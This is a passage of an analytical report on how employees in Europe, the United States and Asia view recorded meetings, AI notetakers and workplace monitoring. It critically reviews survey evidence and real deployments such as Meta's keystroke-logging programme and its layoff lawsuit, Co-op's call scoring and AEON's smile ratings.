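In the journal version of the study, Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann (2023), in *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools*, reduce the five tensions to two dimensions: whether the tools bring safety or risk, and whether employees or managers have control. Combining the two gives four approaches to policy, whose names suggest this arrangement:

| | Managers have control | Employees have control |
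|---|---|---|
| More risk | Surveillance | Meritocratic |
| More safety | Benevolent control | Social contract |

In the design team, surveillance would let the manager search every transcript for evidence against the engineer. Under benevolent control, the manager would still hold the transcripts but use them to help her. Her protection would last only as long as the manager's goodwill, and a successor could change the practice. A meritocratic policy might let engineers use their own records to compete for promotion, which would reward good contributions but make every mistake riskier. Under a social contract, the engineers and the company would agree in advance what the transcripts were for.

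Cardon and colleagues favour the social contract because they think it leads to the fullest discussion of the tools and could give employees more control and a greater sense of safety. In their conference paper, they add that corporate consent forms are often deliberately confusing and that new tools will have unforeseen consequences. A continuing discussion might deal with these problems in a way that a single signature cannot. Most participants also wanted employees to have more say in the rules.

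The interviews are better evidence that employees want a say in the policy than that having a say works. The researchers had adopted the social contract view before they began, and they did not compare teams under the four policies. Some participants, especially Americans, thought that people give up their privacy simply by sharing information or consenting to a recording. Unequal bargaining power could also leave employees with the policy their managers wanted.

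Carradini, Getchell and colleagues (2024), members of the same research group, later turned the idea into advice for managers in *Evidence-based recommendations for recorded-meetings policies*. They recommend open-ended, non-judgemental conversations with employees about the benefits and drawbacks of recording. These should cover when to record and when not to, how to get consent, and who may manage and share recordings. Managers should then take employees' preferences to representatives of personnel, IT and the executive team, who write the policy and ask for a legal review.

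This process gives employees less power than the term "social contract" implies, since they state preferences but other people write the rules. Carradini and colleagues also treat storage periods and AI tools as less urgent topics, but both now look central. The engineer's remark hurt her because the company had kept the transcript for eight months and software could find it in seconds.

### Software that infers emotions

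Emotion inference extends monitoring from what employees say to what they may feel. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew their employers had used emotion inference software on them. The other nine imagined that existing monitoring at their workplaces, such as security cameras, could also detect their moods. To avoid leading participants, the interviewers did not say "AI", "surveillance" or "mental health" unless the participant did first.

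Participants saw the software as a deep violation of privacy. They also expected it to increase emotional labour, the work of managing the feelings one shows on the job, such as smiling while upset. An employer could use the software to check that staff looked cheerful enough, and workers could fake cheerfulness to hide their real feelings. If many did so, the employer would be measuring how well people act and would learn less about their wellbeing than before.

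Roemmich and colleagues also identified harms to workers' reputations, relationships and autonomy. Only six participants had knowingly experienced the software, so the study is better evidence of which harms can occur than of how common they are.

A larger study, *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023), found similar worries in written responses to open-ended survey questions from 395 American adults. Some thought the software could improve their wellbeing or reduce bias, but about 32% saw no benefit to themselves, even though participants had just answered questions about potentially beneficial uses.

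Of those who saw no benefit, 71.7% belonged to a group the researchers considered marginalised, such as people of colour or people with experience of mental illness. The researchers deliberately recruited extra members of these groups, so this figure does not show that the groups were more sceptical. It would be more informative alongside the groups' share of the whole sample.

Many participants feared for their jobs or their health. One person with several health conditions told the researchers that knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health", according to the researchers' school, the University of Michigan School of Information. Participants expected either to conform by managing their expressions or to refuse, for example by quitting. These are predictions, and people who say in a survey that they would quit may not do so.

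Better accuracy would solve only some of these problems. Correcting a false label of depression might help an employee, but an accurate label would still reveal something the employee had chosen to keep private, and the employer could treat them worse because of it. Corvite and colleagues likewise argue that some harms would persist even without errors or bias. Both studies took place in the United States, so we cannot tell from them whether workers elsewhere feel the same.

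### Notetakers in daily use

In 2020, most participants in the three-country study were judging tools they had barely used. Recording has since become more routine. Users of Roam, an American virtual office program, recorded 22% of their online calls in January 2026, up from 12% a year earlier, according to The Irish Times (2026). Many recurring meetings are recorded automatically. The 22% share is still lower than what the American early adopters reported in 2020, but Roam's figure also includes casual chats, some only two minutes long.

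The tools have also created problems that the interview participants did not anticipate. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes notetakers that stay in a call after their owners leave, record the gossip that follows and email the transcript to the whole team. Participants in 2020 worried mainly about managers and algorithms, but here employees lose control over which colleagues see what they said, even though no manager decided to monitor them.

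Accounts of self-censorship have also become more concrete. In Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?*, a consultant describes people who feel "on guard" because they are thinking about who will read the transcript. One company director asked for the recording to stop before reading a statement to the board. Some job candidates and interviewers also ask not to be recorded, because interviews can reveal a person's age or family situation.

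The consultancy also says that 84% of professionals filter their comments or talk differently when they know an AI tool is recording. It gives no source for the figure, and talking differently could range from swearing less to hiding a safety problem. The accounts show that some people hold back, but not how much useful information their employers lose.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the automotive trial by Baeuerle and colleagues, who showed 42 developers an AI notetaker and then surveyed them. The survey asked whether they would agree to recording if the company deleted the recording after processing and used it for nothing else, and their answers averaged 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). Of the 35 who answered a further question, 33 said they would use such a tool if the company dealt with their concerns. Of 40 respondents, 28 were dissatisfied with how few of their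 meetings had minutes, which gave them a practical reason to want one.

When asked for reasons against recording, 12 developers mentioned personal or confidential data. Four mentioned misuse beyond the original purpose, four thought recording inhibits open discussion and creative ideas, and four disliked having tentative statements put on record. People who write down a reason unprompted probably feel it more strongly than people who agree with it in a questionnaire, so more than four would likely hold back when recorded.

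The developers also rated possible safeguards from 1 (very important) to 6 (not important). An easy way to start and stop recording scored 1.76, and automatic removal of personal data scored 1.87. They rated deleting the recording and having a person approve the minutes as less important, at 2.58 each. A pause button lets people speak freely when they need to, without relying on what the company does later.

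The researchers worked at Bosch and universities in Germany, so their results can usefully be compared with the worries Germans expressed in 2020. The results suggest that strict limits can make recording acceptable even where privacy concerns are strong. But the two groups answered different questions about different tools, so the difference between them does not prove that German attitudes have softened.

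Some early hopes for AI as a tactful adviser have also found support. *Are We On Track?* (2025) tested AI prompts that asked people in a meeting to reconsider its goals. One participant said the AI "prompted us to reconsider a point without anyone feeling attacked", and nine of 15 thought such prompts could help team dynamics or shared responsibility. The prompts concerned the meeting's purpose, not any individual's performance, which may explain why nobody took offence.

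Newer accounts from Asia contain much less evidence. Harrison and Macchiarella write that East Asian employees often accept recording quietly but choose their words more carefully, though they offer this as professional opinion. The Chinese participants in 2020 objected openly when a researcher asked them, but they might still have said nothing in a meeting with their boss, where an objection could have consequences for them.

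## Opinion surveys of acceptance in Europe, the United States and Asia

Interviews with 50 professionals can show what worries people about recorded meetings. To learn how common those worries are, and whether they are more common in Germany than in the United States, researchers need to ask many people in several countries the same question. Many international polls on AI do this, but few cover monitoring. Most cover whether people trust AI or like having it at work, and neither is a good guide to whether they would accept being monitored.

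The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) covered 26,415 people. Among Danish respondents, 86% had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, but only 19% had a positive view of using such technology to monitor workers.

Trust in AI is different from acceptance of monitoring, since an employee can trust an AI notetaker to write accurate minutes and still object to her manager reading them. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and more than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Desmarais (2025), reporting for Euronews, puts the share who were willing at 46%. Trust was higher in emerging economies, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, and Australians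 were the least likely to think that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, at 30%.

Workers who feel watched do not necessarily object to it. In an ADP survey reported in *Workplace Monitoring* (Hayes, Northup and Richardson, 2025), nearly a third of workers felt constantly watched. The share was 35% in the Asia-Pacific region and 41% in Singapore, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring puts well-being, productivity at risk, report warns*. These figures may reflect how much employers monitor, how openly they do it or how sensitive employees are to it.

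Two other surveys address acceptance more directly and reach beyond Europe. *Bosses without a heart* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of students from 48 countries about AI in management. The software company Qualtrics asked office workers in seven countries whether they would share their messages, and published the results in *As AI Increases in the Workplace, Employees Are Open to Their Employers* (2024).

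| What it measures | Survey | Sample and date | Question | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of monitoring | European Commission | 26,415 people in 27 EU countries, April to May 2024 | View of digital technologies, including AI, for "monitoring workers" | Positive: EU 31%, Malta 63%, Poland 50%, Latvia and Romania 47%, Denmark and France 19%, Sweden 17%, Germany 14% |
| Acceptance of sharing messages | Qualtrics | 1,000 office workers in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and the US, March 2024 | Willingness to share work messages and email text to improve employees' experience | Probably or definitely yes: 43% (all countries combined) |
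| Attitude to AI in management | Mantello and colleagues | 1,015 students at one university in Japan, July to December 2020 | Average of three answers on AI that rates staff, AI that screens applicants, and worry about autonomy | Neutral or favourable: Japan 64%, South Korea 56%, China 42%, Europe and North America 25% |
| Approval of AI at work | European Commission | As above | View of robots and AI in the workplace | Positive: EU 62%, Denmark 86%, Greece and Portugal 48% |
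| Trust in AI | University of Melbourne | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Willingness to trust AI | Willing: 46% |
| Feeling watched | Hayes and colleagues | Nearly 38,000 workers in 34 markets, published March 2025 | Whether the employer constantly watches them | Yes: nearly a third; Asia-Pacific 35%, Singapore 41% |

The European Commission paid for its own survey. Qualtrics sells software for analysing what employees say, KPMG sells advice on AI, and ADP sells payroll services, so all three have a commercial interest in how employers manage their staff.

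None of these surveys gives comparable national figures on monitored communication for Europe, the United States and Asia. Comparisons within Europe use large samples, but those between Europe and Asia rely mostly on a few dozen Western students in Japan.

### Monitoring in 27 European countries

For the Eurobarometer, Verian interviewed people in their mother tongues and asked how positively or negatively they saw the use of digital technologies, including AI, for eight activities at work. Of all respondents, 31% had a positive view of monitoring workers and 63% had a negative one, including 28% who were very negative. The question did not mention meetings, email or chat, so some people may have pictured a camera in a warehouse and others a manager reading messages. The sample also included students and pensioners, and people with jobs were somewhat more positive about every activity.

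Opinions varied as much with the purpose as with the country. Across the EU, 67% had a positive view of using the technology for workers' safety, 49% for allocating tasks and shifts, 36% for assessing performance and 16% for dismissing people automatically. In Sweden, 82% approved of the safety uses and 68% of gathering extra information on job applicants, but only 17% approved of monitoring. The gap of 65 percentage points between safety and monitoring in Sweden is larger than the 49-point gap between Malta and Germany on monitoring. In the Netherlands, 58% approved of storing workers' personal data, but only 25% approved of assessing their performance. This fits the theory that people judge the use of information more by its setting than by the amount held.

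Adding up the positive answers hides how strongly people object. Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2026), in *Beyond Positive Response Rates*, reanalysed the Eurobarometer data to deal with this. They gave "very positive" a value of 1, "somewhat positive" 0.7, "somewhat negative" 0.4 and "very negative" 0, and spread the "don't know" answers in proportion to the others. They then measured how far each country's pattern of answers was from two extremes, one where everybody is very positive and one where everybody is very negative:

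Score = distance from the negative extreme ÷ (distance from the negative extreme + distance from the positive extreme)

For Belgium, the distances on gathering information about applicants were 0.6056 and 0.5865, which gives a score of 0.508. Scores on monitoring ranged from 0.319 in Austria to 0.580 in Malta. Denmark and France both had 19% positive answers, but Denmark scored 0.332 and France 0.360 because the score also reflects how strongly people objected and leaves out those with no opinion. Such differences are small, and the two methods ranked the countries almost identically on monitoring (a rank correlation of 0.96), so the simple percentages are good enough for most purposes.

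The scores do not divide Europe neatly into cultural blocs. Roszkowska and Wachowicz describe a Nordic pattern of welcoming AI for safety and rejecting it for surveillance. Sweden and Denmark fit this pattern, ranking 26th and 24th of the 27 countries on monitoring, but Finland ranked sixth, with a score of 0.487. Latvia ranked second and neighbouring Estonia 20th.

Power distance, the cultural measure that should predict acceptance of monitoring, also predicts it poorly here. France scores high on it and Denmark scores among the lowest in the world, yet equally few people in the two countries approved of monitoring. EU law alone cannot explain the differences between countries, because the same data protection regulation applies in Malta and Germany. National employment law could explain part of them.

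People who knew how their employer used digital technologies to manage staff were also more positive about all eight activities than people who did not (63% against 36% for allocating tasks). Familiarity could reduce fear, but managers both know more about these systems than other staff and have more to gain from them. Employers that are open about the systems may also have employees who are both better informed and more trusting.

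Europeans agreed far more on rules than on monitoring itself. In the same survey, 72% thought it important to limit automated monitoring, 77% to involve workers and their representatives in designing and adopting new technology, and 82% to protect workers' privacy.

Other recent surveys cannot easily fill the gaps. Roszkowska and Wachowicz list several, including an OECD survey on people's experience of new technologies. They note that a large European survey of working conditions covers monitoring but does not consistently separate AI from older systems, and that a survey of workplace risks does not measure employees' attitudes directly. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) focuses more on the use of technology and its effects, such as stress, than on whether people accept it.

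### Students from 48 countries on a Japanese campus

Mantello and colleagues make the most direct comparison of East Asian and Western attitudes, and describe the contrast as stark. Their article is about emotion inference, which they call "emotional AI". They sent a questionnaire to 14 online classes at Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University, an international university in southern Japan.

However, the three questions behind the main result do not mention emotions. The researchers asked students whether managers should use "AI/smart algorithms" to measure employees' performance, whether managers should use them to screen job applicants, and whether the students worried about protecting their autonomy at work as AI spread. The researchers deliberately did not define emotional AI at the start, and when they asked students to choose a definition, 45% picked software that reads emotions, 34% software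 that displays them and 21% software with human consciousness. The results are therefore evidence about AI in management generally, and only indirectly about emotion inference or recorded meetings.

The researchers averaged the three answers into a score from 1 (very worried) to 5 (not worried). The answers were only moderately consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.61 and would have been 0.70 without the question on autonomy. Mantello and colleagues kept that question because they expected cultures to differ on it. But a student who approves of AI for rating salespeople and fears for her own independence can get the same average score as one who is lukewarm about both.

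The Western sample was tiny, with only 20 students from Europe and 17 from North America. The chart that compares countries shows 32 of them, of whom 24 scored below 3, the neutral point. This is the article's "overwhelming majority of 75%". Even if these 32 people were a random sample of Western students, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. They are not a random sample, and Europeans who choose to study in Japan may differ a good deal from those who stay at home.

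Mantello and colleagues also counted neutral students as accepting. Of the 180 Japanese students they classed as accepting, 118 scored from 3 to just under 3.5, which is neutral or barely favourable. If only scores of 3.5 and above count as acceptance, the share falls from 64% to 22% among the Japanese, from 42% to 14% among the Chinese and from 56% to 11% among the South Koreans. None of the 32 Western students scored that high, so a difference remains, but it is between worried Western students and East Asian students who were mostly undecided rather than enthusiastic.

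Attitudes to AI bosses also differ widely within Asia. Japanese students were 22 percentage points more likely than Chinese students to be neutral or favourable, a larger gap than the 17 points between Chinese students and those from Europe and North America. After the researchers took account of sex, income, subject, religion and familiarity with AI, Japanese students were the most accepting among the ten largest national groups, followed by the Vietnamese, Chinese and South Koreans. Indian students were the most anxious, followed by the Bangladeshis and Indonesians.

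Mantello and colleagues suggest that Confucianism explains the acceptance in East Asia because it emphasises harmony, duty and respect for authority. They may be right, but they did not measure Confucian values, and their explanation does not account for the large difference between Chinese and Japanese students. The Japanese students were also the only group answering in their own country. Foreign students of any culture who expect to work in Japan have reason to worry about software that compares them with Japanese colleagues.

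Other evidence suggests that people in Japan do care about privacy. *Emotional AI in education and toys*, a survey of the Japanese population, found that people who worried more about privacy violations had less favourable attitudes to emotion-reading AI in both schools and toys.

### What employees will share, and on what terms

Qualtrics asked employees whether they would voluntarily give their employer access to work-related instant messages and email text, to help find and deal with problems in their experience at work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *A surprisingly high number of workers say they’re okay with their employer*). In response, 43% answered "probably yes" or "definitely yes". Qualtrics reports that 27% would probably or definitely refuse, which leaves about 30% who answered "maybe".

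In its headline, the company describes three-quarters of employees as "open" to such analysis. It can reach that figure only by including everyone who answered "maybe", and an employer who needs consent cannot count those answers as consent.

Willingness to take part also varied widely by rank. Only 27% of employees without managerial duties would probably or definitely take part, compared with 71% of top executives. If those figures and the 43% average come from the same question, and middle managers were no keener than top executives, then managers and executives made up at least 36% of the sample. Most companies have a much smaller proportion of managers, so 27% is probably a better guide to how ordinary staff would respond.

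Comfort depended on the source of the data:

- Employees were most comfortable with the analysis of IT support tickets, written survey answers and meeting transcripts.
- They were less comfortable with email and chat messages.
- They were least comfortable with social media, even if the analysis was anonymous.

The relatively high acceptance of meeting transcripts is surprising, since people tend to speak more freely than they write. Perhaps employees regard a meeting as semi-public because colleagues are already listening, whereas a direct message has one intended reader. Employees can also see when a recording starts and adjust what they say, but an email archive includes messages written years before anyone expected the employer to analyze them.

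Employees who trusted their senior leaders were more willing to share their data. Of these employees, 55% would probably or definitely share it, while 53% of those who did not trust their leaders would probably or definitely refuse. As with the earlier surveys on trust, this does not show whether the trust or the willingness came first. Employees worried most about invasion of privacy, followed by data security and misinterpretation. Those who would refuse said the best ways to change their minds were to explain how the employer would use the data and who could see it, and to let them withdraw later.

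All this concerns what Qualtrics calls passive listening. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, Qualtrics's chief workplace psychologist, says that listening is open, reports only on groups and has no bad consequences for people because of what they said, whereas monitoring is often secret and can lead to punishment. His example of listening is a company that holds a quarterly webinar and tells staff that it will analyse the questions in the chat for common themes.

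The distinction is useful because it identifies the conditions that matter to employees, but it describes the employer's conduct, not the technology. The same software can count complaints about workload across a department and find the person who complained. Granger himself recommends combining data on behaviour, surveys and comments to predict who will perform well, leave or make an extra effort. An employer could use such predictions to improve conditions for everybody, but predicting which employees will leave requires data on individuals, which makes the promise to report only on groups hard to keep.

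Acceptance can be high when recording is strictly limited. In a survey of automotive developers by Baeuerle and colleagues, more than half of the 41 people who answered a question about recording under strict limits chose a plain yes. The developers had a strong personal reason to agree, since they estimated that they spent 51% of their working time in meetings and that full use of the system could make about a fifth of those meetings unnecessary.

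Two of the three researchers worked for Bosch, the kind of company that would use the system, and the employees most opposed to recording may not have replied. Still, most of these developers, surveyed by researchers based in Germany, would agree to be recorded for meeting minutes, while only 14% of Germans in the Eurobarometer had a positive view of monitoring workers in general. A question about "monitoring" lets people imagine the worst use, which the developers' question ruled out. The developers also wanted to be able to delete meetings from the central database and to see practical demonstrations of the privacy features, which suggests that a written promise alone would not satisfy them all.

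### Polls on candour and consent

Korn Ferry's article states without a source that 84% of professionals speak differently when an AI tool records them. The figure probably comes from Wood's report *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025*. Wood is a marketing executive at Fellow, which sells an AI notetaker, and the report is based on Fellow's own survey.

Fellow does not state how many people it surveyed, where they lived or exactly what it asked. The 84% refers to notetaker users in its summary but to all respondents in the main text. Of the respondents, 41% worked in information technology and 31% in operations, so they probably thought about data security more than most employees do. Three-quarters used an AI notetaker, compared with 19% in a survey of 1,000 full-time professionals by the software marketplace Software Finder. Fellow also advertises its product as the secure choice, so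 it benefits when customers worry about what other notetakers record.

The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people change what they say. The true share in an ordinary office probably lies between 84% and the roughly 10% of automotive developers who wrote, unprompted, that recording inhibits open discussion. Wood also reports a more troubling figure: 47% of users said a notetaker had recorded or shared something they did not intend it to capture. The same doubts about the sample apply, but this figure at least concerns a specific event.

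The evidence on consent is better documented. *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings*, published by the Californian television station KEYT, describes an online survey of 500 employed American adults on 8 July 2026. The law firm Kolmogorov Law paid for the survey and wrote the article. A third of the workers had been in a meeting with an AI notetaker, and another 22% could not say whether anyone had recorded them.

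The survey then asked the 167 people who had met a notetaker whether anyone had requested their permission first.

| Asked for permission | Share |
|---|---|
| Always | 34.7% |
| Sometimes | 36.5% |
| Never, but saw the notetaker in the meeting | 25.1% |
| Learned of the recording only afterwards | 3.6% |

The law firm adds the last three rows and concludes that consent was inconsistent or absent for 65% of these workers. That is correct, but more than half of that 65% had been asked at least some of the time. The clearest failures, in the last two rows, come to 29%. Because the sample is small, each figure could be wrong by up to about 8 percentage points. Employees may also disagree about whether an on-screen banner counts as a request.

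A law firm could gain clients from the finding that many companies record without permission, but the survey's date, sample size and answer options are public, and its result is plausible because many notetakers join meetings automatically. Of all 500 workers, 19% had discovered afterwards that someone had recorded or transcribed a meeting or call without their knowledge. Asked what they would do if a company repeatedly recorded them without consent, 29% said they would complain to the company, 29% would talk to a lawyer or join a lawsuit, and 14% would do nothing. The last figure is probably too low, because it is easier to say in a questionnaire that you would complain than to do it.

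This poll covers only the United States, and Fellow gives no national figures. Neither source can show whether employees in Europe or Asia are more careful about what they say, or whether colleagues there ask permission more often.

### Why national scores can mislead

People with the same opinion can answer the same question differently. Some prefer the middle of a scale, others prefer the ends, and some tend to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests. These habits vary between countries. For example, psychologists have found that Japanese respondents choose the midpoint more often than Americans do, which could explain some of the neutral answers from Japanese students in the survey by Mantello and colleagues.

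Comparing each country's answers to several questions can reveal such habits. In the Eurobarometer, Romanians were among the most positive about monitoring (47%) but the least positive about safety technology (50%), a difference of 3 percentage points, compared with 65 in Sweden. Romanians may see the two uses as similar, or many may have given much the same answer to every question, in which case their answers would be weak evidence that they accept monitoring. The Maltese were not simply saying yes to everything, because Malta was at or near the top for most activities but almost exactly at the EU average for automatic dismissal.

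Translation can also create differences between countries. The English word "monitoring" can describe a nurse checking a patient, while a translator into German might choose *Überwachung*, which also means surveillance. Austria and Germany had two of the three lowest scores on monitoring, which could be partly due to a shared word or similar employment law. Wording cannot explain every difference, however, because Greece scored 0.342 and Cyprus 0.472, and most people in both countries speak Greek.

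Samples from different countries may also contain different kinds of people. The University of Melbourne and KPMG matched their samples to each country's population by age, gender and region, according to Human Resources Online. But if people answer online, even a matched sample in a poorer country can contain too many educated city dwellers, who tend to like technology more. This could partly explain the higher trust in emerging economies.

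Regional averages depend heavily on how much each country counts towards them. Mantello and colleagues compared Japanese, South Korean and Chinese students, of whom 58% were neutral or favourable, but most of the students were Japanese. Weighting the three groups by national population would have made China dominate and lowered the figure to about 44%. The EU average is weighted by population, so Germany counts far more than Malta, and a company with an office in Malta would learn little from it.

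Fear of the employer may be the hardest problem, because it makes people look more accepting than they are. Employees who doubt that a company survey is anonymous have good reason to say they approve of the company's monitoring software. This doubt is likely to be stronger where employers can dismiss people easily or where criticising a superior is risky, so acceptance could appear highest in the countries where employees are most afraid. Public polls such as the Eurobarometer reduce the problem because the employer isn't involved, but people may still be guarded with an interviewer.

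Researchers can partly get around this with a list experiment. They show half of the employees four harmless statements, such as "I prefer morning meetings", and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I object to the recording of our meetings". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the difference implies that about 60% of employees object, although almost nobody has revealed their own view. Suppose a multinational asks its staff directly, and 30% object in Malaysia and 55% in the Netherlands, but the list experiment gives 60% in both places. Objections would then be equally common in the two workforces, which would differ only in how safe employees feel expressing them.

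## What happened when employers used these systems

Real deployments show how employees behave when objecting to their employer's software could get them into trouble, which polls and short experiments miss. The evidence is also messier, because most accounts come from leaked messages, court filings, whistleblowers or the employer's press office, and the people behind each of these sources have a reason to leave things out.

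### Meta's plan to train AI on its employees' work

In April 2026 Meta told its employees about the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that logged keystrokes and mouse movements so that Meta's AI models could learn how people use computers. Meta said the models were good at coding but lacked basic skills such as choosing from a dropdown menu, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Employees could not opt out at first. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, summarises BBC reporting that Meta also promised the data was "not used for any other purpose".

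A keystroke log can contain a whole chat message, including a sentence the writer deleted before sending, so the tool could capture chats even though it was not a notetaker or a message scanner. Employees worried that it would record passwords, immigration documents and card details. Some also feared that Meta would use the data to build AI that could replace them. Better security could have addressed the worry about sensitive data, but not the fear of replacement, because those employees objected to the tool's stated purpose.

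A petition against the programme had more than 1,500 signatures by early June and later passed 1,800, about 2% of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees. That share is a poor measure of how many objected, because signing meant openly opposing the company while it was laying people off. Employees who didn't sign may have approved of the programme, put up with it or been afraid to sign.

In early June, Meta let employees pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. The petitioners replied that Meta should scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever". Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought the company was unlikely to grant every exemption request. A pause button had been one of the most popular safeguards among the automotive developers who tried an AI notetaker, but they had in mind a recorder that somebody would start for a particular meeting.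 Meta's tool ran all day, so an employee would have needed 16 pauses to avoid it for eight hours.

Later that month, a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) describes screenshots seen by Business Insider, which indicated that the exposed material included private conversations, performance-related information and transcriptions. On 22 June, Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reported that Meta had paused the programme. The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. One angry employee agreed there was no sign of malicious access, but complained that Meta had not locked the data down "as originally promised".

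Employees had protested for two months and won a half-hour pause before a security failure stopped the programme. The protest may still have mattered, since a company already facing a petition has more reason to act quickly. The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta had said that taking part would be optional if the programme came back, but had not explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained a model on any of it.

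### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

Meta also announced in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of the employees selected for layoff sued the company anonymously in federal court in California. All had taken protected leave and requested or received a disability adjustment, according to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reports that the case appears to be the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

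The employees allege that Meta scored and ranked people with several AI systems. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists an internal assistant, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own communications and documents, dashboards showing how much each person used AI, AI-assisted performance reviews, and productivity scores. The scores allegedly drew on keystrokes, screen content, browser history, messages and email from company devices. The employees say the systems kept measuring their activity while they were on leave, which lowered their scores.

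That could happen without anybody intending it. Suppose two employees each complete 20 logged tasks a week, and one takes 12 weeks of maternity leave in a 26-week period. Her total is 14 × 20 = 280, and her colleague's is 26 × 20 = 520. She looks 46% less productive, although they work at the same rate. Dividing each total by the weeks worked would remove the gap.

Meta says the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. A personnel director said in a sworn statement that business leaders chose whom to dismiss using neutral criteria such as job level, tenure, location, skills and past performance ratings, and that leave and disability played no part.

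Both sides could be partly right, because a person can make the final choice from a list that software scores have influenced. The employees say their performance reviews depended partly on how much they had adopted AI, and Meta names past ratings among its criteria. If time on leave lowered someone's rating, a manager could have acted on that rating without ever opening a dashboard.

There is also no proof that data from the suspended training programme went into any score. The employees describe the same kinds of data, such as keystrokes and screen content, but a company can collect those with more than one tool. The performance information in the June exposure doesn't prove it either, because a logger would capture a review whenever a manager typed one. If the programme's data was used for scoring, Meta broke its promise about the data's purpose within weeks of making it.

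Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to halt the dismissals while the employees took their claims to private arbitration. He found that they had raised "serious questions" but did not find that they were likely to win, because the two sides' statements conflicted and nobody had yet tested Meta's account. Arbitrators could later compensate them for lost pay, insurance and shares. He was more concerned about four employees on Meta-sponsored visas, who might have only 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. He ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had selected them (Chowdhury, 2026, *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US*).

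Orrick's most recently reported view is less favourable to the employees. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that he said on 24 August they were unlikely to get an order preserving their jobs and benefits. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably succeed, and he thought the claims were better suited to arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. He was deciding whether to grant emergency protection, so his remarks do not settle whether AI scores influenced who was laid off.

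The audit matters because employees can rarely see how an employer used its software. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit* (2026), Orrick observed that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". Arbitration is also confidential, so a former employee who obtained proof that a score penalised maternity leave might be unable to show it to others.

### Scores for talking to customers

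Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills and probate, uses AI to score customer calls. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), drawing on an article in The Guardian, reports that the software, powered by OpenAI's models, analyses calls against more than 50 criteria and gives managers pass-or-fail scores. The firm had introduced it within the previous couple of months, and it covers dozens of staff, whose callers include people who have recently lost a relative.

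One employee called the system "oppressive and dystopian" and contrasted it with being listened to occasionally for compliance. These staff already expected somebody to check some of their calls, so the objection is to the amount of monitoring. Co-op's managing director for the business described that amount as a benefit. She said AI lets the firm review every conversation, which makes its service more consistent and its coaching better informed. Co-op says the tool supports human decisions rather than making them.

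With so many criteria, even an accurate system will often be wrong about something. Suppose an employee handles every call perfectly, and the software marks each of 50 criteria correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. All 50 marks would be correct in about 36% of her calls (0.98⁵⁰), so she would receive at least one undeserved fail in the other 64%. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, and Co-op has not published how accurate its system is. But a manager checking the fails would have to listen to a large share of the calls, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

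Co-op says the monitoring is for quality and coaching, but managers can also use the scores to assess performance, and the firm reportedly uses the data in part to find ways to increase sales. Staff therefore appear to be monitored for both development and evaluation, which the call-centre experiment kept separate. A probate adviser may mention another service to a grieving caller because she expects her manager to see a fail if she doesn't. The published criticism comes mainly from one employee and a trade union official, so it is unclear how many other staff share it.

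Burger King announced a lighter form of monitoring in February 2026, an AI assistant in employees' headsets that can detect phrases such as "please" and "thank you". The company was piloting it in 500 American restaurants. It said it wanted to help managers understand patterns of service and coach staff, without scoring individuals for particular phrases. Recognising a phrase is easier than judging empathy, but a cashier who says "thank you" because the system is listening is not necessarily friendlier.

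In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints over software that analysed recorded customer calls for keywords and signs of the speakers' emotional state. Staff used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back, and the bank also aimed to control call quality and make its agents more efficient. It had not properly informed customers about the voice analysis. The authority's published decision is much stronger evidence of the bank's practice than a whistleblower's account would be, but it focuses on customers and contains much less about how the agents felt.

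In Japan, the supermarket chain AEON introduced a system in about 240 shops that rates employees' smiles and greetings, including the volume and tone of their voices. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2024 that AEON had first tried it with about 3,400 staff in eight shops, and that their service had improved by up to 1.6 times in three months. That figure comes from the company, and it may only reflect how well staff learned to score on the software. AEON presented the tool as training and included game elements. Critics in Japan objected that a standard smile ignores differences between people and adds to the strain on staff who already deal with abusive customers. The American workers interviewed about emotion inference also expected it to add to their strain.

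### Workplace chat and predictions about staff

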